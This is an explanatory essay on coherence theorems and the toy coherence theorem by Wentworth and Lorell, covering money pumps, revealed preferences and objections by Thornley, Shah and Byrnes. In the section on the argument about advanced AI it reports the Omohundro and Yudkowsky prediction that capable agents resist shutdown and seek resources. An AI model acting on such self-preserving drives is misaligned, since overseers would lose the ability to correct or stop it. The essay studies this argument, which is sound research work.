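# Coherence theorems for agents: the toy theorem and the search for realistic ones

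## What a coherence theorem says, and the terms it uses

A coherence theorem is a result in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Its general form is that an agent whose choices do not defeat one another acts as if it had given every outcome a number and were trying to get the highest one. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists have worked with such results since the 1940s, and since about 2007 writers on artificial intelligence have also used them to predict how very capable machines would behave.

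The standard illustration is a traveller with circular preferences. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work, sets the example in the San Francisco Bay Area. The traveller prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Starting in San Jose, she pays $20 for a taxi to San Francisco, $20 for another to Oakland, and $20 for a third back to San Jose. She is back where she started with $60 less, and nothing in her preferences stops her from repeating the trip.

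No set of numbers can represent how much she likes each city. San Francisco would have to score above San Jose, Oakland above San Francisco, and San Jose above Oakland, so San Jose would have to score above itself. This is the same cycle that costs her the $60. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would save her the fares, but the argument doesn't show which ranking she should have.

It also assumes that she cares only about which city she is in and how much money she has. A woman who lives in San Jose, works in San Francisco and spends her weekends in Oakland rides the same loop without wasting anything.

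### The vocabulary

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, detailed enough to determine what can happen next. The traveller's state is her city and the cash in her purse. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in every situation it could face, including ones that never come up. An example is "from San Jose go to San Francisco, from San Francisco go to Oakland, from Oakland go to San Jose". A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the agent sees the state. The taxi world is an MDP because where a ride takes her depends on where she gets in and what she tells the driver, not on how she got there.

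*Utility* is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and it has meaning only in comparison with the agent's other utilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses fruit as an example. If Alice values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple, we can assign a utility of 1 to an apple, 2 to an orange and 0.5 to a plum. Doubling all three numbers would not change which trades she makes. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Alice can trade one apple for a coin flip that gives her an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The flip has an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, and the apple has a utility of 1, so she should take the trade.

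A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer infers from what the agent chooses when it has several options. If the traveller could stay in San Jose but pays to go to San Francisco, she reveals a preference for San Francisco over San Jose, even if she says otherwise.

A *dominated policy* is one for which some available alternative is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. In another of the essay's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had refused every trade, she would still have 8 apples and 1 orange. Her policy is therefore dominated however much she values oranges, as long as she prefers more apples to fewer.

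### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences among gambles amount to maximising expected utility. They considered *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of San Francisco and a 30% chance of San Jose. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and L ≻ M if it strictly prefers L. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. There are four axioms:

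- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. The circular traveller breaks this one.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of L and N is worse than M. No prize is so bad that the tiniest risk of it outweighs everything else.
- Independence: if L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of the same third thing to both sides does not reverse a preference.

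If an agent's preferences obey all four axioms, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that u is unique up to scale and starting point, so au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a. Conversely, any agent that maximises expected utility obeys the axioms. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a machine-checked proof of the theorem in the proof language Lean 4.

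The construction gives the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. For a traveller with consistent tastes, these might be San Francisco and San Jose. Oakland's utility is then the probability p at which she is indifferent between Oakland for certain and a gamble that gives San Francisco with probability p and San Jose otherwise. Completeness and continuity guarantee that such a p exists. Independence lets us replace Oakland with that gamble in any lottery. Doing the same for every other intermediate outcome reduces each lottery to a single chance of San Francisco against San Jose. This chance of San Francisco equals the lottery's expected utility, and the traveller prefers lotteries in which it is larger.

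### Representation and dominance

This theorem shows that no utility function describes the preferences of an agent that breaks an axiom, but not that the agent loses anything as a result. Results of this type, which derive a utility function from axioms about preferences, are *representation theorems*. A *dominance theorem* would derive the utility function from the assumption that the agent never follows a dominated policy. Arbital calls both kinds "coherence theorems", although its opening definition (an agent must be consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens") fits only dominance theorems.

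People usually try to show that violating an axiom leads to losses by constructing a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. The taxi rides are a money pump against circular preferences. For independence, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adapts the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first requires u($1m) > 0.9 u($5m), while the second requires 0.45 u($5m) > 0.5 u($1m), which simplifies to 0.9 u($5m) > u($1m) and contradicts the first.

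The pump uses a switch that starts at A, which gives you a certain $1 million. You can move it to B, which gives you a 90% chance of $5 million. A coin flip will decide whether you get what the switch is set to (tails) or nothing (heads). Before the flip, you prefer B's 45% chance of $5 million to A's 50% chance of $1 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. You now prefer the certain million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back to A. You have lost two cents, and you would have lost one if the coin had landed heads, so leaving the switch at A would have been better either way.

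This is persuasive, but it depends on the agent's lack of foresight as well as its preferences. Someone who expected the second payment could decline to make the first. In a footnote, Yudkowsky described such examples only as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

### The argument about advanced AI

Omohundro, a computer scientist, and later Yudkowsky built a prediction on these ideas. It has three premises:

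1. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility will, in some situations, follow a dominated policy.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not follow dominated policies.
3. Agents that maximise expected utility behave in predictable ways, and some of those ways are dangerous.

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, came to the first premise because he was unhappy with axioms. He granted that it is hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history must obey some list of principles, but thought it much easier to argue that disobeying them leaves the machine worse off. So he recast the axioms as "vulnerabilities", ways of wasting space, time, matter or usable energy with no benefit by the agent's own standards. For choices with known outcomes, the vulnerability is circular preferences, such as a loop among Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley.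 For bets with known odds, such as roulette, and bets whose odds must be judged, such as horse races, it is accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. He concluded that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

Omohundro supported the second premise with a story about a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution removes such faults only when they arise and reduce the number of offspring, and the bird's ancestors had not encountered car bumpers. Omohundro argued that a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for its vulnerabilities ahead of time and remove them. Yudkowsky's version is more guarded. He allowed that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argued that if a powerful AI makes no mistakes that humans can spot, it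 will look to them like an agent with consistent preferences.

The third premise makes the argument alarming. An agent with almost any goal does better if it keeps running and has more resources, so in Omohundro's example a chess program resists being switched off and aims to build a spaceship. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) set out the same tendencies for a research audience. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defended a more modest conclusion, that coherence exerts a pressure towards goal-directedness.

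### Do any such theorems exist?

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to the first premise. He wrote that people in AI safety had been citing theorems for it for over a decade, but that no theorem states it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem and does not concern dominated policies. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities, and of a related result by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. Cox's theorem and the betting arguments known as Dutch books constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it presupposes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley found that Omohundro's derivation ignored completeness, and so assumed that an agent without cyclic preferences ranks all options.

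The confusion he complained of is easy to find. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro said the "basic content" of the expected utility theorem is that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is vulnerable to losing resources for nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not show that such agents are exploitable, but *AI prediction case study 5*, which is otherwise critical of Omohundro's forecasts, also credits them with having done so.

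Thornley thought money pumps could not fill this gap, because a money pump rests on substantive assumptions about how the agent chooses. An agent that cannot rank some pairs of outcomes can escape the money pump for completeness by never taking anything worse than what it has already turned down, and the most careful money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. Continuity raises a separate problem, because an agent can violate it without a sure loss. For example, an agent that violates continuity might accept no risk of some disaster, however small. It will pay a penny to cut the risk from one in a thousand to zero, and the same penny to cut it from one in a trillion to zero. That may be foolish, but the loss is not sure, because the agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny.

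The replies were mostly about what "coherence theorem" means. Defenders pointed out that Yudkowsky had always used a looser definition: a coherence theorem shows that if you are not "shooting yourself in the foot in sense X", then you have coherence property Y. Under that definition, the term covers a rough family of theorems that includes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. They added that every theorem has conditions, and that an English summary will always omit some of them.

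One critic of Thornley's post proved a small theorem. Let A(x, y) be the price an agent would pay to move from world x to world y, and suppose the agent cannot be money-pumped, meaning that no series of moves that ends where it began collects a positive total from the agent. Then if A(x, y) and A(y, z) are both positive, A(z, x) must be negative, since otherwise the moves from x to y to z and back to x would collect a positive total. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that it only rules out cycles. It does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility, and it assumes completeness, because A assigns a price to every pair of worlds.

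Both sides have a point about usage. Yudkowsky did define the term loosely, but at least one earlier writer on AI safety had described the theorems in the narrow way that Thornley attacked, as showing that any system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or wastes resources. Thornley has the better case on the argument about AI. The first premise needs X to be following no dominated policy and Y to be maximising expected utility, and none of the cited results connects the two without extra assumptions. His criticism leaves open what can be proved once someone states those assumptions explicitly.

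*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell (August 2024), proves a coherence theorem for a very simple agent. It uses revealed preferences, so nobody has to offer the agent a trade. The theorem assumes a world without chance and an agent that sees the whole state, has no memory apart from it, and is exactly optimal. Only the state of the world at the last time step has value. A realistic theorem would have to cover agents that make small errors in a world that is partly random and partly hidden from them. It could not supply them with correct probabilities in advance, as von Neumann and Morgenstern do, or assume that they can rank every pair of outcomes. It would also have to account for the computation that thinking takes. Levine calls unlimited computation a "serious drawback" of the classical picture, in which an agent updates its beliefs exactly and searches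 a space of possible futures that grows exponentially.

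## The toy theorem and its proof

The agent in the toy theorem lives in a deterministic Markov decision process, where nothing happens by chance. Time runs in steps from 0 to T, and the agent acts at every step before T. Its choice of action may depend on both the state and the time. Each possible state of the world at time T has a numerical value, and nothing before T has one.

A policy is optimal for a given set of final-state values if, from every state and at every time, it leads to a final state worth at least as much as any other reachable one. This must hold even from states the agent would never enter by following the policy. If all final states are worth the same, every policy is optimal, so a theorem can rule out policies only if it excludes this case.

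In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies are optimal only for uniform values. They add that these are exactly the policies with inconsistent revealed preferences "transitively between all final states". Proving that such policies exist takes a few lines, but proving the exact description takes longer, and its wording needs correcting.

### A table of values

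Wentworth's earlier post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (April 2024), introduces coherence with an example from ordinary programming. A cache stores results so that a program does not have to compute them again. Suppose a program caches the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, those entries alone show that the cache is corrupt. Wentworth calls a cache coherent when every small part of it satisfies the relation it should. If the first two Fibonacci numbers are right and the relation holds everywhere, the whole cache is right.

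He then moves to a game. The player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. There are four possible moves:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

A move that would lead outside the range does nothing. Only the final number earns points, and how many depends on which number it is.

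From any starting number there are about a million sequences of ten moves, but the player can avoid trying them all by working backwards. Let V[n, t] be the best final score that the player can still get from the number n at time t. At the end, this is simply the score of n. One turn before the end, it is the best score among the numbers that a single move can produce. The same step gives the values two turns before the end, then three, and so on. The whole job takes 1,000 entries (100 numbers at ten times), each of them the largest of four numbers already in the table. For states in general, the rule is

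V[S, t] = max V[S′, t+1], taken over the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

This is a simple case of the Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning over several steps.

Suppose the final score is the number itself. From 23, the four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so with one turn left 23 is worth 70. With two turns left it is worth 76, and the right move is to 25, because 3 × 25 + 1 = 76. Moving to 70, the highest of the four, leads to 72 at most. A player with the table needs to look only one move ahead, because the entries already account for the later moves.

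The scores enter the table only at the last time step. At every earlier step, the entries are related in the same way whatever the scores are. For example, V[23, 5] must equal the largest of V[22, 6], V[23, 6], V[25, 6] and V[70, 6], whether the player wants high numbers, low numbers or primes. These conditions depend only on the rules of the game, so an observer can look for incoherence without knowing the player's goal.

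Wentworth concludes that a system acting on a table that violates these conditions does not maximise any utility function over final states. This is a little too strong, because a faulty table matters only if it changes what the agent does. For example, adding 10 to every entry for time 5 in a correct table breaks the relations between time 5 and its neighbours. But the agent only compares entries for the same time, so it makes the same moves as before and is still optimal. Later in the post, Wentworth drops the table and asks which policies fit *some* coherent table, and the August theorem answers that question.

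### The proof

In one example, an agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and its policy is always to stay put. An agent that starts in state S could end in any state, but it ends in S. If the policy is optimal, S must therefore be worth at least as much as every other final state. The same argument applies to every state, so they are all worth the same. The policy is optimal only for uniform values, which proves that such policies exist.

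For the general case, take a policy that is optimal for some final-state values and fill in the table backwards from those values. At each step, the policy must move to a state with the highest entry among those it can reach. Now suppose the agent can move to either A or B from each of two states at time t − 1, and it moves to A from one and to B from the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference between A and B at time t. Choosing A requires V[A, t] ≥ V[B, t], and choosing B requires V[B, t] ≥ V[A, t], so the two entries must be equal.

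The next step carries this equality forward to the final states. Let F(A, t) be the final state the policy reaches from A at time t. Because the policy is optimal, V[A, t] is the value of F(A, t), and V[B, t] is the value of F(B, t). These two final states must then have the same value, so a reversal early on can force a tie between outcomes many steps later.

If the policy's reversals force X and Y to have the same value, and likewise Y and Z, then X and Z must also have the same value, even if the agent never had to choose between them. This is what "transitively" means in the theorem. When such chains of ties connect all the final states, every final state must have the same value.

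It remains to show that if the chains do not connect everything, some non-uniform values fit. In a short argument, Wentworth and Lorell sort the final states into groups, putting two states in the same group if the ties force their values to be equal. One group ranks above another if the policy sometimes ends in the first when it could have ended in the second. Two groups are left unranked if the policy never faces a choice between them. The rankings contain no cycles, they argue, "since any cycle would be another inconsistent preference". The groups can therefore be listed from worst to best with every ranked pair in the right order. The policy is optimal if each state's value is its group's position in this list.

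### A cycle without a reversal

The remark about cycles does not follow from the definition, as an example in the April post shows. At time 1, an agent swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, or a pizza for a cookie, depending on which it holds. Suppose that its only options are to keep what it has or make the swap, and that time 2 is the end. If the policy is optimal, the carrot is worth at least as much as the cookie, the pizza at least as much as the carrot, and the cookie at least as much as the pizza, so all three must be worth the same.

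Yet this agent never reverses a choice. It always takes the carrot over the cookie, and its choice from each of the other pairs is also fixed. No two of its starting positions offer the same pair of options, so with only one move, no policy in this world could show an inconsistent preference as the August post defines it. Under that definition, the theorem would imply that some non-uniform values fit the agent, but none do. The theorem is correct only if a cycle also counts as an inconsistency, which is evidently what Wentworth and Lorell meant.

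Economists who study consumers have long distinguished the two conditions. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey tests of whether a record of purchases could come from someone maximising a utility function. The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time and forbids a shopper from revealing a preference for one basket over another and later revealing the opposite. The generalized axiom forbids cycles of any length. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) gives an example of three purchases that form a cycle, and so violate the generalized axiom, although no two of them conflict. The two axioms are equivalent when there are only two goods, but with more goods the pairwise test can miss a cycle.

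Wentworth's April post considers two conventions for how an agent treats ties. The first requires the agent to choose at random between options of equal value. A policy that never randomises then has no ties, so the cookie cycle would make the cookie worth more than itself, which is a contradiction. Even giving all three foods the same value doesn't fit, since the agent would then have to randomise. The second convention lets the agent break ties in any way, so the cycle only implies that the three foods have equal value.

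The August theorem uses the more permissive convention, so it needs the exception for uniform values. Dziewulski and colleagues report the same difficulty with shoppers, because a utility function that gives everything the same score can explain any purchases. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people prefer more goods to fewer. Final states in general have no such natural order, so Wentworth and Lorell exclude the uniform case.

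### The theorem restated

Wentworth and Lorell's proof supports a more precise statement than the one they give. The restatement below comes from their proof and does not appear in the post.

Draw a point for each final state. Draw an arrow from X to Y whenever there is some state, at some time before T, from which the policy ends in X although the agent could have reached Y. An arrow therefore means "chosen when the other was available", a relation that the economist Marcel Richter used in the 1960s to study choice in general. Then:

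1. The policy is optimal for final-state values V exactly when V(X) ≥ V(Y) for every arrow from X to Y.
2. Uniform values are the only ones that fit exactly when, by following arrows, one can get from every final state to every other.

The first statement only restates the definition of optimality. The policy is optimal from a given state and time when the final state it reaches is worth at least as much as every other final state reachable from there. The arrows are exactly these comparisons.

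For the second, suppose that arrows lead from X to Y, perhaps through other final states. Values can't rise along an arrow, so V(X) ≥ V(Y). If arrows also lead back from Y to X, the two values are equal. If arrows lead both ways between every pair of final states, the values are uniform.

Now suppose instead that no path of arrows leads from some X to some Y. Give the value 0 to X and to every final state that one can get to from X along arrows. Give the value 1 to all the rest, which include Y. The policy could fail to be optimal only if some arrow led from a 0 to a 1. But the state at the end of that arrow would then lie on a path from X, and it would have received a 0. The policy is therefore optimal for these values, and they are not uniform. ∎

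This construction is cruder than the sorted list in the post, which gives every group its own value, but it is enough for the theorem. Graph theorists call these groups strongly connected components. Within each one, you can get from any point to any other by following arrows.

Single departures from the policy give us all the arrows we need, so we don't have to trace every possible route through the world. At each state and time, we compare the final state the policy reaches with the ones it would reach if it made one different move and then went back to following the policy. Suppose the policy ends in X but a long alternative route leads to Y. At each step along that route, we write down where the policy would end if it took over from there. The list begins with X and ends with Y, and whenever an entry differs from the one before it, a single departure accounts for the arrow between them.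 Together these arrows form a path from X to Y. An observer can therefore check a policy as locally as a cache. In the number game, this means looking at four moves in each of 1,000 positions.

The restatement also connects the theorem with dominated policies. If the arrows link every final state to every other, then for any non-uniform values, there is at least one starting position from which the policy ends up with less than it could have had. A policy computed from the value table does better from that position and at least as well from every other, so it dominates the original policy. This proves, for one small class of worlds, the kind of link that Thornley could not find in the literature. The proof assumes that if the agent cares about anything, one number per final state can express what it cares about.

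A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that coherence theorems normally derive a utility function from preferences, so assigning utilities to outcomes at the outset assumes most of what should be proved. This objection applies to the argument about reversals, which assumes that the values exist and works out what they must be like. It applies less to the construction with 0s and 1s, which starts from the agent's choices alone and produces values that fit them. The theorem does assume, without deriving it, that the agent cares only about the final state.

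### The three foods with numbers

Give the agent with the cookie, the carrot and the pizza two moves instead of one. At each move it can keep what it has or swap, and the swaps are the same as before: cookie for carrot, carrot for pizza, pizza for cookie. Let a cookie be worth 2 at the end, a carrot 1 and a pizza 3. Working backwards gives this table:

| Food in hand | Value at the end | Value with one move left | Best move | Value with two moves left | Best move |
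|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 2 | 2 | keep | 3 | swap for carrot |
| Carrot | 1 | 3 | swap for pizza | 3 | either |
| Pizza | 3 | 3 | keep | 3 | keep |

With two moves left, the agent swaps a cookie for a carrot, its least favourite food, so that it can then swap the carrot for a pizza. With one move left, it keeps the cookie. The arrows compare final states and contain no conflict, although someone who watched only the individual swaps might think the agent had changed its mind about carrots. The arrows lead from pizza to cookie, from pizza to carrot and from cookie to carrot, and none leads back. The policy is optimal for any values with pizza ≥ cookie ≥ carrot, such as 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 5 and 5.

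If the agent instead always swaps with one move left, then under the same values it loses 1 when holding a cookie, gains 2 when holding a carrot, and loses 1 when holding a pizza. In general, if the cookie is worth a, the carrot b and the pizza c, the changes are b − a, c − b and a − c, which always add up to zero. Unless all three are zero, at least one is negative, and an agent holding the corresponding food would do better to keep it. So only uniform values fit this policy, whatever the agent does with its earlier move.

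A smaller change to the consistent policy gives an intermediate result. Suppose the policy stays as in the table (with the agent swapping when it has a carrot and two moves left), except that with one move left the agent swaps a pizza for a cookie. An agent that starts with a cookie and two moves still swaps it for a carrot and then a pizza, although it could have kept the cookie. An agent that has a pizza and one move left ends with a cookie, although it could have kept the pizza. The cookie and the pizza must therefore be worth the same. The agent never ends with a carrot, so no arrow leads out of the carrot, and the carrot can be worth less than the other two. Values of 1 for the cookie, 1 for the pizza and 0 for the carrot fit the policy exactly.

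### How little the theorem excludes

With one move left, there are eight possible policies, because the agent can keep or swap each of the three foods. Six of them each match a different one of the six ways to rank the foods from best to worst. The theorem excludes the other two, always swapping and always keeping. An agent that always keeps its food reveals a preference for cookie over carrot, carrot over pizza and pizza over cookie, which is the reverse of the circle revealed by always swapping.

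In larger worlds the proportion can be far smaller. If the policy never ends in some final state, no arrow leads out of that state, so the policy is optimal when that state has value 0 and all others have value 1. A policy that fits only uniform values must therefore end in each possible final state from at least one starting point. If the agent can again get from any state to any other in one step, the excluded policies are the ones whose last move takes different states to different final states. With three states, that is 6 of the 27 possible last moves. With ten states, it is about 0.04%.

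Adding one food outside the circle is enough to make a circular policy optimal for non-uniform values. Suppose there is also an apple, which the agent can keep or swap for a cookie, and no swap leads to an apple. The agent swaps the apple for a cookie and goes round from cookie to carrot to pizza as before. This policy is optimal if the apple has value 0 and each of the other foods has value 1. The same would be true if the circle contained a thousand foods. The agent could accurately be described as an apple avoider with no other preferences, but that is hardly what people mean by an agent with a goal.

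For this reason the groups are more informative than knowing only that some non-uniform values fit. The apple avoider has two groups, the apple and everything else, while the consistent agent in the table has three, one for each food. An agent that draws only one distinction among a thousand outcomes can escape the theorem's exclusion, as can an agent that draws many fine ones.

In some worlds the theorem excludes no policy. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* described worlds shaped like a forest, in which paths branch but never merge. Suppose there is an arrow from X to Y because the agent ends in X when it could have ended in Y. Only one path leads to Y, so any arrow out of Y must come from a choice further along that path. Following the arrows always leads to later choices, so they can't form a circle. Every policy is therefore optimal for some non-uniform values, as long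 as there is at least one real choice to make.

The commenter's example was a language model, treated as an agent whose state is the text so far and whose action is to add the next token (a word or a piece of one). Adding tokens to two different texts of the same length can never produce the same text, so every language model counts as coherent, which the commenter found unsatisfying. Another reader raised the same point about the August theorem, for an agent that always starts in the same place, and Wentworth answered "Technically correct". The objection doesn't apply to the cookie cycle because its paths merge, since an agent can end with a cookie either by keeping one or by giving up a pizza.

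## Why the theorem needs values on final states only

The most common objection to coherence arguments is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, set it out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). For any policy, let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after the history h (everything that has happened so far), and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and an agent that deviates from it gets less, so the policy maximises U.

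Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise a utility function of this kind, and there is no particular way to exploit either, but neither has a goal in the ordinary sense. Shah thought people would probably build AI systems with goals, but he denied that this follows from the systems' intelligence alone.

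Defenders of coherence arguments mostly accept the construction. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rate its actual history above every other. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls Shah's argument "technically sound" and objects only that it misses a connection between the axioms and goals. Wentworth and Lorell respond by specifying in advance what the utility function may depend on. In their theorem, it may depend only on the final state.

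### Rewards along the way

If the agent in the toy theorem could also collect a reward for each action, any policy could be made optimal, whatever the values of the final states. Let M be the gap between the best and worst final-state values, and suppose the agent gets a reward greater than M each time it follows the policy. By departing from the policy, it would lose more than M in rewards and gain at most M at the end. Even the agent that always swaps its food, which fitted only uniform values before, would then be optimal. With the earlier values (cookie 2, carrot 1, pizza 3), M is 2, so a reward of 3 per swap is enough. An agent with a pizza and one move left gets 3 if it keeps the pizza and 3 + 2 = 5 if it swaps it for a cookie.

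Wentworth and Lorell rule this out by fixing every reward before time T at zero. That is stricter than it needs to be, because the construction works only if the rewards can depend on actions. If they depend on just the state and the time, a reversal between A and B still shows that the two have equal value at that time. What the rewards do break is the link between one time and the next. In a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth gave a formula for rewards that produce any table of values whatever. Simplified, and with a sign corrected, it is

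u(S, t) = V[S, t] − max V[S′, t+1], taken over the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

If an entry in the number game is 20 higher than the best entry one move later, a reward of 20 for holding that number at that time accounts for the difference. The corrupt table is then correct for an agent with unusual preferences. Such rewards don't help the always-swapping agent, because any table that fits its circle of choices must still give the three foods the same value.

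Sparse rewards fall between these cases. A commenter asked Wentworth about an agent that cares about the state at one intermediate time as well as the final state. He replied that the theorem would extend to this case, and to sparse rewards generally, as long as there was plenty of "empty space" in which the reward was zero. Suppose there are ten moves, with rewards at times 5 and 10. For the first five moves, the entries V[S, 5] serve as final-state values, so the theorem applies as if time ended there. It also applies to the last five moves. But the reward at time 5 can be anything, so we can no longer infer from the agent's later choices what the states at time 5 are worth to it. Each extra time with a reward splits the timeline into shorter stretches. With a reward at every time, each stretch is a single move, and only direct comparisons like the ones between foods are left.

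Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a constraint on optimisation "at a distance". They compare it to electric fields, where some arrangement of charges will produce any field, but a field in empty space has to obey strict equations. On their account, if no interesting values for far-off outcomes fit an agent's behaviour, then whatever it maximises must be mostly short-range. We can quantify how much the short-range part must matter. Suppose a policy is optimal for final-state values plus rewards for actions, and the total rewards of any two runs from the same start differ by at most c. The final state it reaches is then worth at most c less than the best one available. So an agent that gives up a lot of final-state value can be a maximiser only if its total rewards for actions can differ between runs by at least that much.

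### Histories in the state

Setting intermediate rewards to zero is not enough if the final state records how the agent got there. The commenter who asked about intermediate rewards imagined a building with two doors and two prize rooms. An agent goes to room A if it enters by the front door and to room B if it enters by the side door. It could reach either room from either door, so this policy is optimal only if the rooms are worth the same.

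Suppose the state includes the route, and the agent gets 3 extra points for walking straight ahead. Room A is worth 5 and lies straight ahead from the front door, while room B is worth 4 and lies straight ahead from the side door. The agent then gets 8 for A and 4 for B if it enters from the front, and 5 for A and 7 for B if it enters from the side. The policy of walking straight ahead is now optimal, although the values are not uniform. "Room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are now different final states, and the agent never has to choose between them.

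If every state records its whole history, paths never merge, and the theorem excludes no policy that has a real choice at some point. Shah's construction also works again. The total reward along a path depends only on the history, so we can assign it to the final state as its value.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, noted that the theorem is just as empty for an agent with a fixed start in a world shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each final state, so any path the agent takes is the best way to get where it ends up. The real world may be like this, because the known laws of physics are reversible and a complete description of the world on 1 January 2050 would in principle determine what happened before. Byrnes pointed out that a preference for never using one's little finger could then be restated as a preference about the exact speeds of air molecules on that date.

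Byrnes regarded this as an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many different routes lead to the same endpoint. Suppose you care only about what a ledger says in 2050. You can do whatever you like for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it. If nobody could alter the ledger, Byrnes would say that you really care about your conduct and that the ledger is just a way of implementing that preference.

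Wentworth replied that the toy theorem assumes an agent that sees the entire state. No real agent sees every molecule, so he thought a proper treatment would need a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent gets only signals of the state. That is probably right, but the toy proof doesn't work in that setting. A simpler repair keeps full observation and lets the final-state values depend only on a description that leaves out the route, such as which room the agent is in. The agent with two doors must then value the rooms equally again, though this repair requires someone to choose the description.

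This bears on the complaint that the theorem begs the question by assuming utilities over outcomes. Wentworth answered that the utilities express what it means to optimise something. He had argued in an earlier post that pushing part of the world towards some states rather than others amounts to maximising a utility function over that part. The toy theorem starts from such a function over something far away and describes which policies could be maximising it. The commenter accepted this scope, but replied that for any system you can choose a description of its long-run effects under which they are exactly what it was optimising for. Wentworth said the theorem needs no notion of which resources matter, only of what is far away in space and time. He is right about resources, but the two-door example shows that specifying what is far away isn't enough when that includes a record of the route.

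### One run and the whole policy

The theorem takes the agent's whole policy as given, including its choices in situations it may never meet. In the number game, a policy specifies 1,000 moves, but someone who watches a single run sees only ten of them. If the run ends at 41, the observer can assign 41 a value of 1 and every other number a value of 0, and every move the agent made is then optimal. A single run, however long, therefore can't show that an agent is incoherent in the theorem's sense.

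Shah made a similar point about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Without chance, its axioms require little more than transitive preferences. If the outcomes are whole histories, an observer sees the agent choose only one of them, and a ranking that puts that history first can always satisfy the axioms.

More runs from different starting points can settle the question. For the always-swapping agent, it takes three one-move runs, one starting from each food. Anyone with a copy of a program can restart it from any number of states, and a reviewer of Shah's post argued that we can specify this kind of counterfactual behaviour quite well in practice. Shah agreed that once this behaviour is specified, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility is not empty. But he asked how specifying it could help an argument whose only premise about a future AI is that the AI is intelligent.

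Even the whole policy is not enough unless we limit what the utility function can depend on, because Shah's U fits a complete policy as easily as a single run.

### Caring about how one acts

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes discusses Yudkowsky's example of a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. Yudkowsky treats this as a waste of money. Byrnes suggests that the customer may not care about pizza and may instead enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, in which case he is "buying cheap entertainment".

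Byrnes distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action ends, ideally long after, from preferences that can depend on what happens during it. People have both. A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour and integrity. Even if Bob does nothing he would regret, his conduct might fit only silly values over final states, or none at all.

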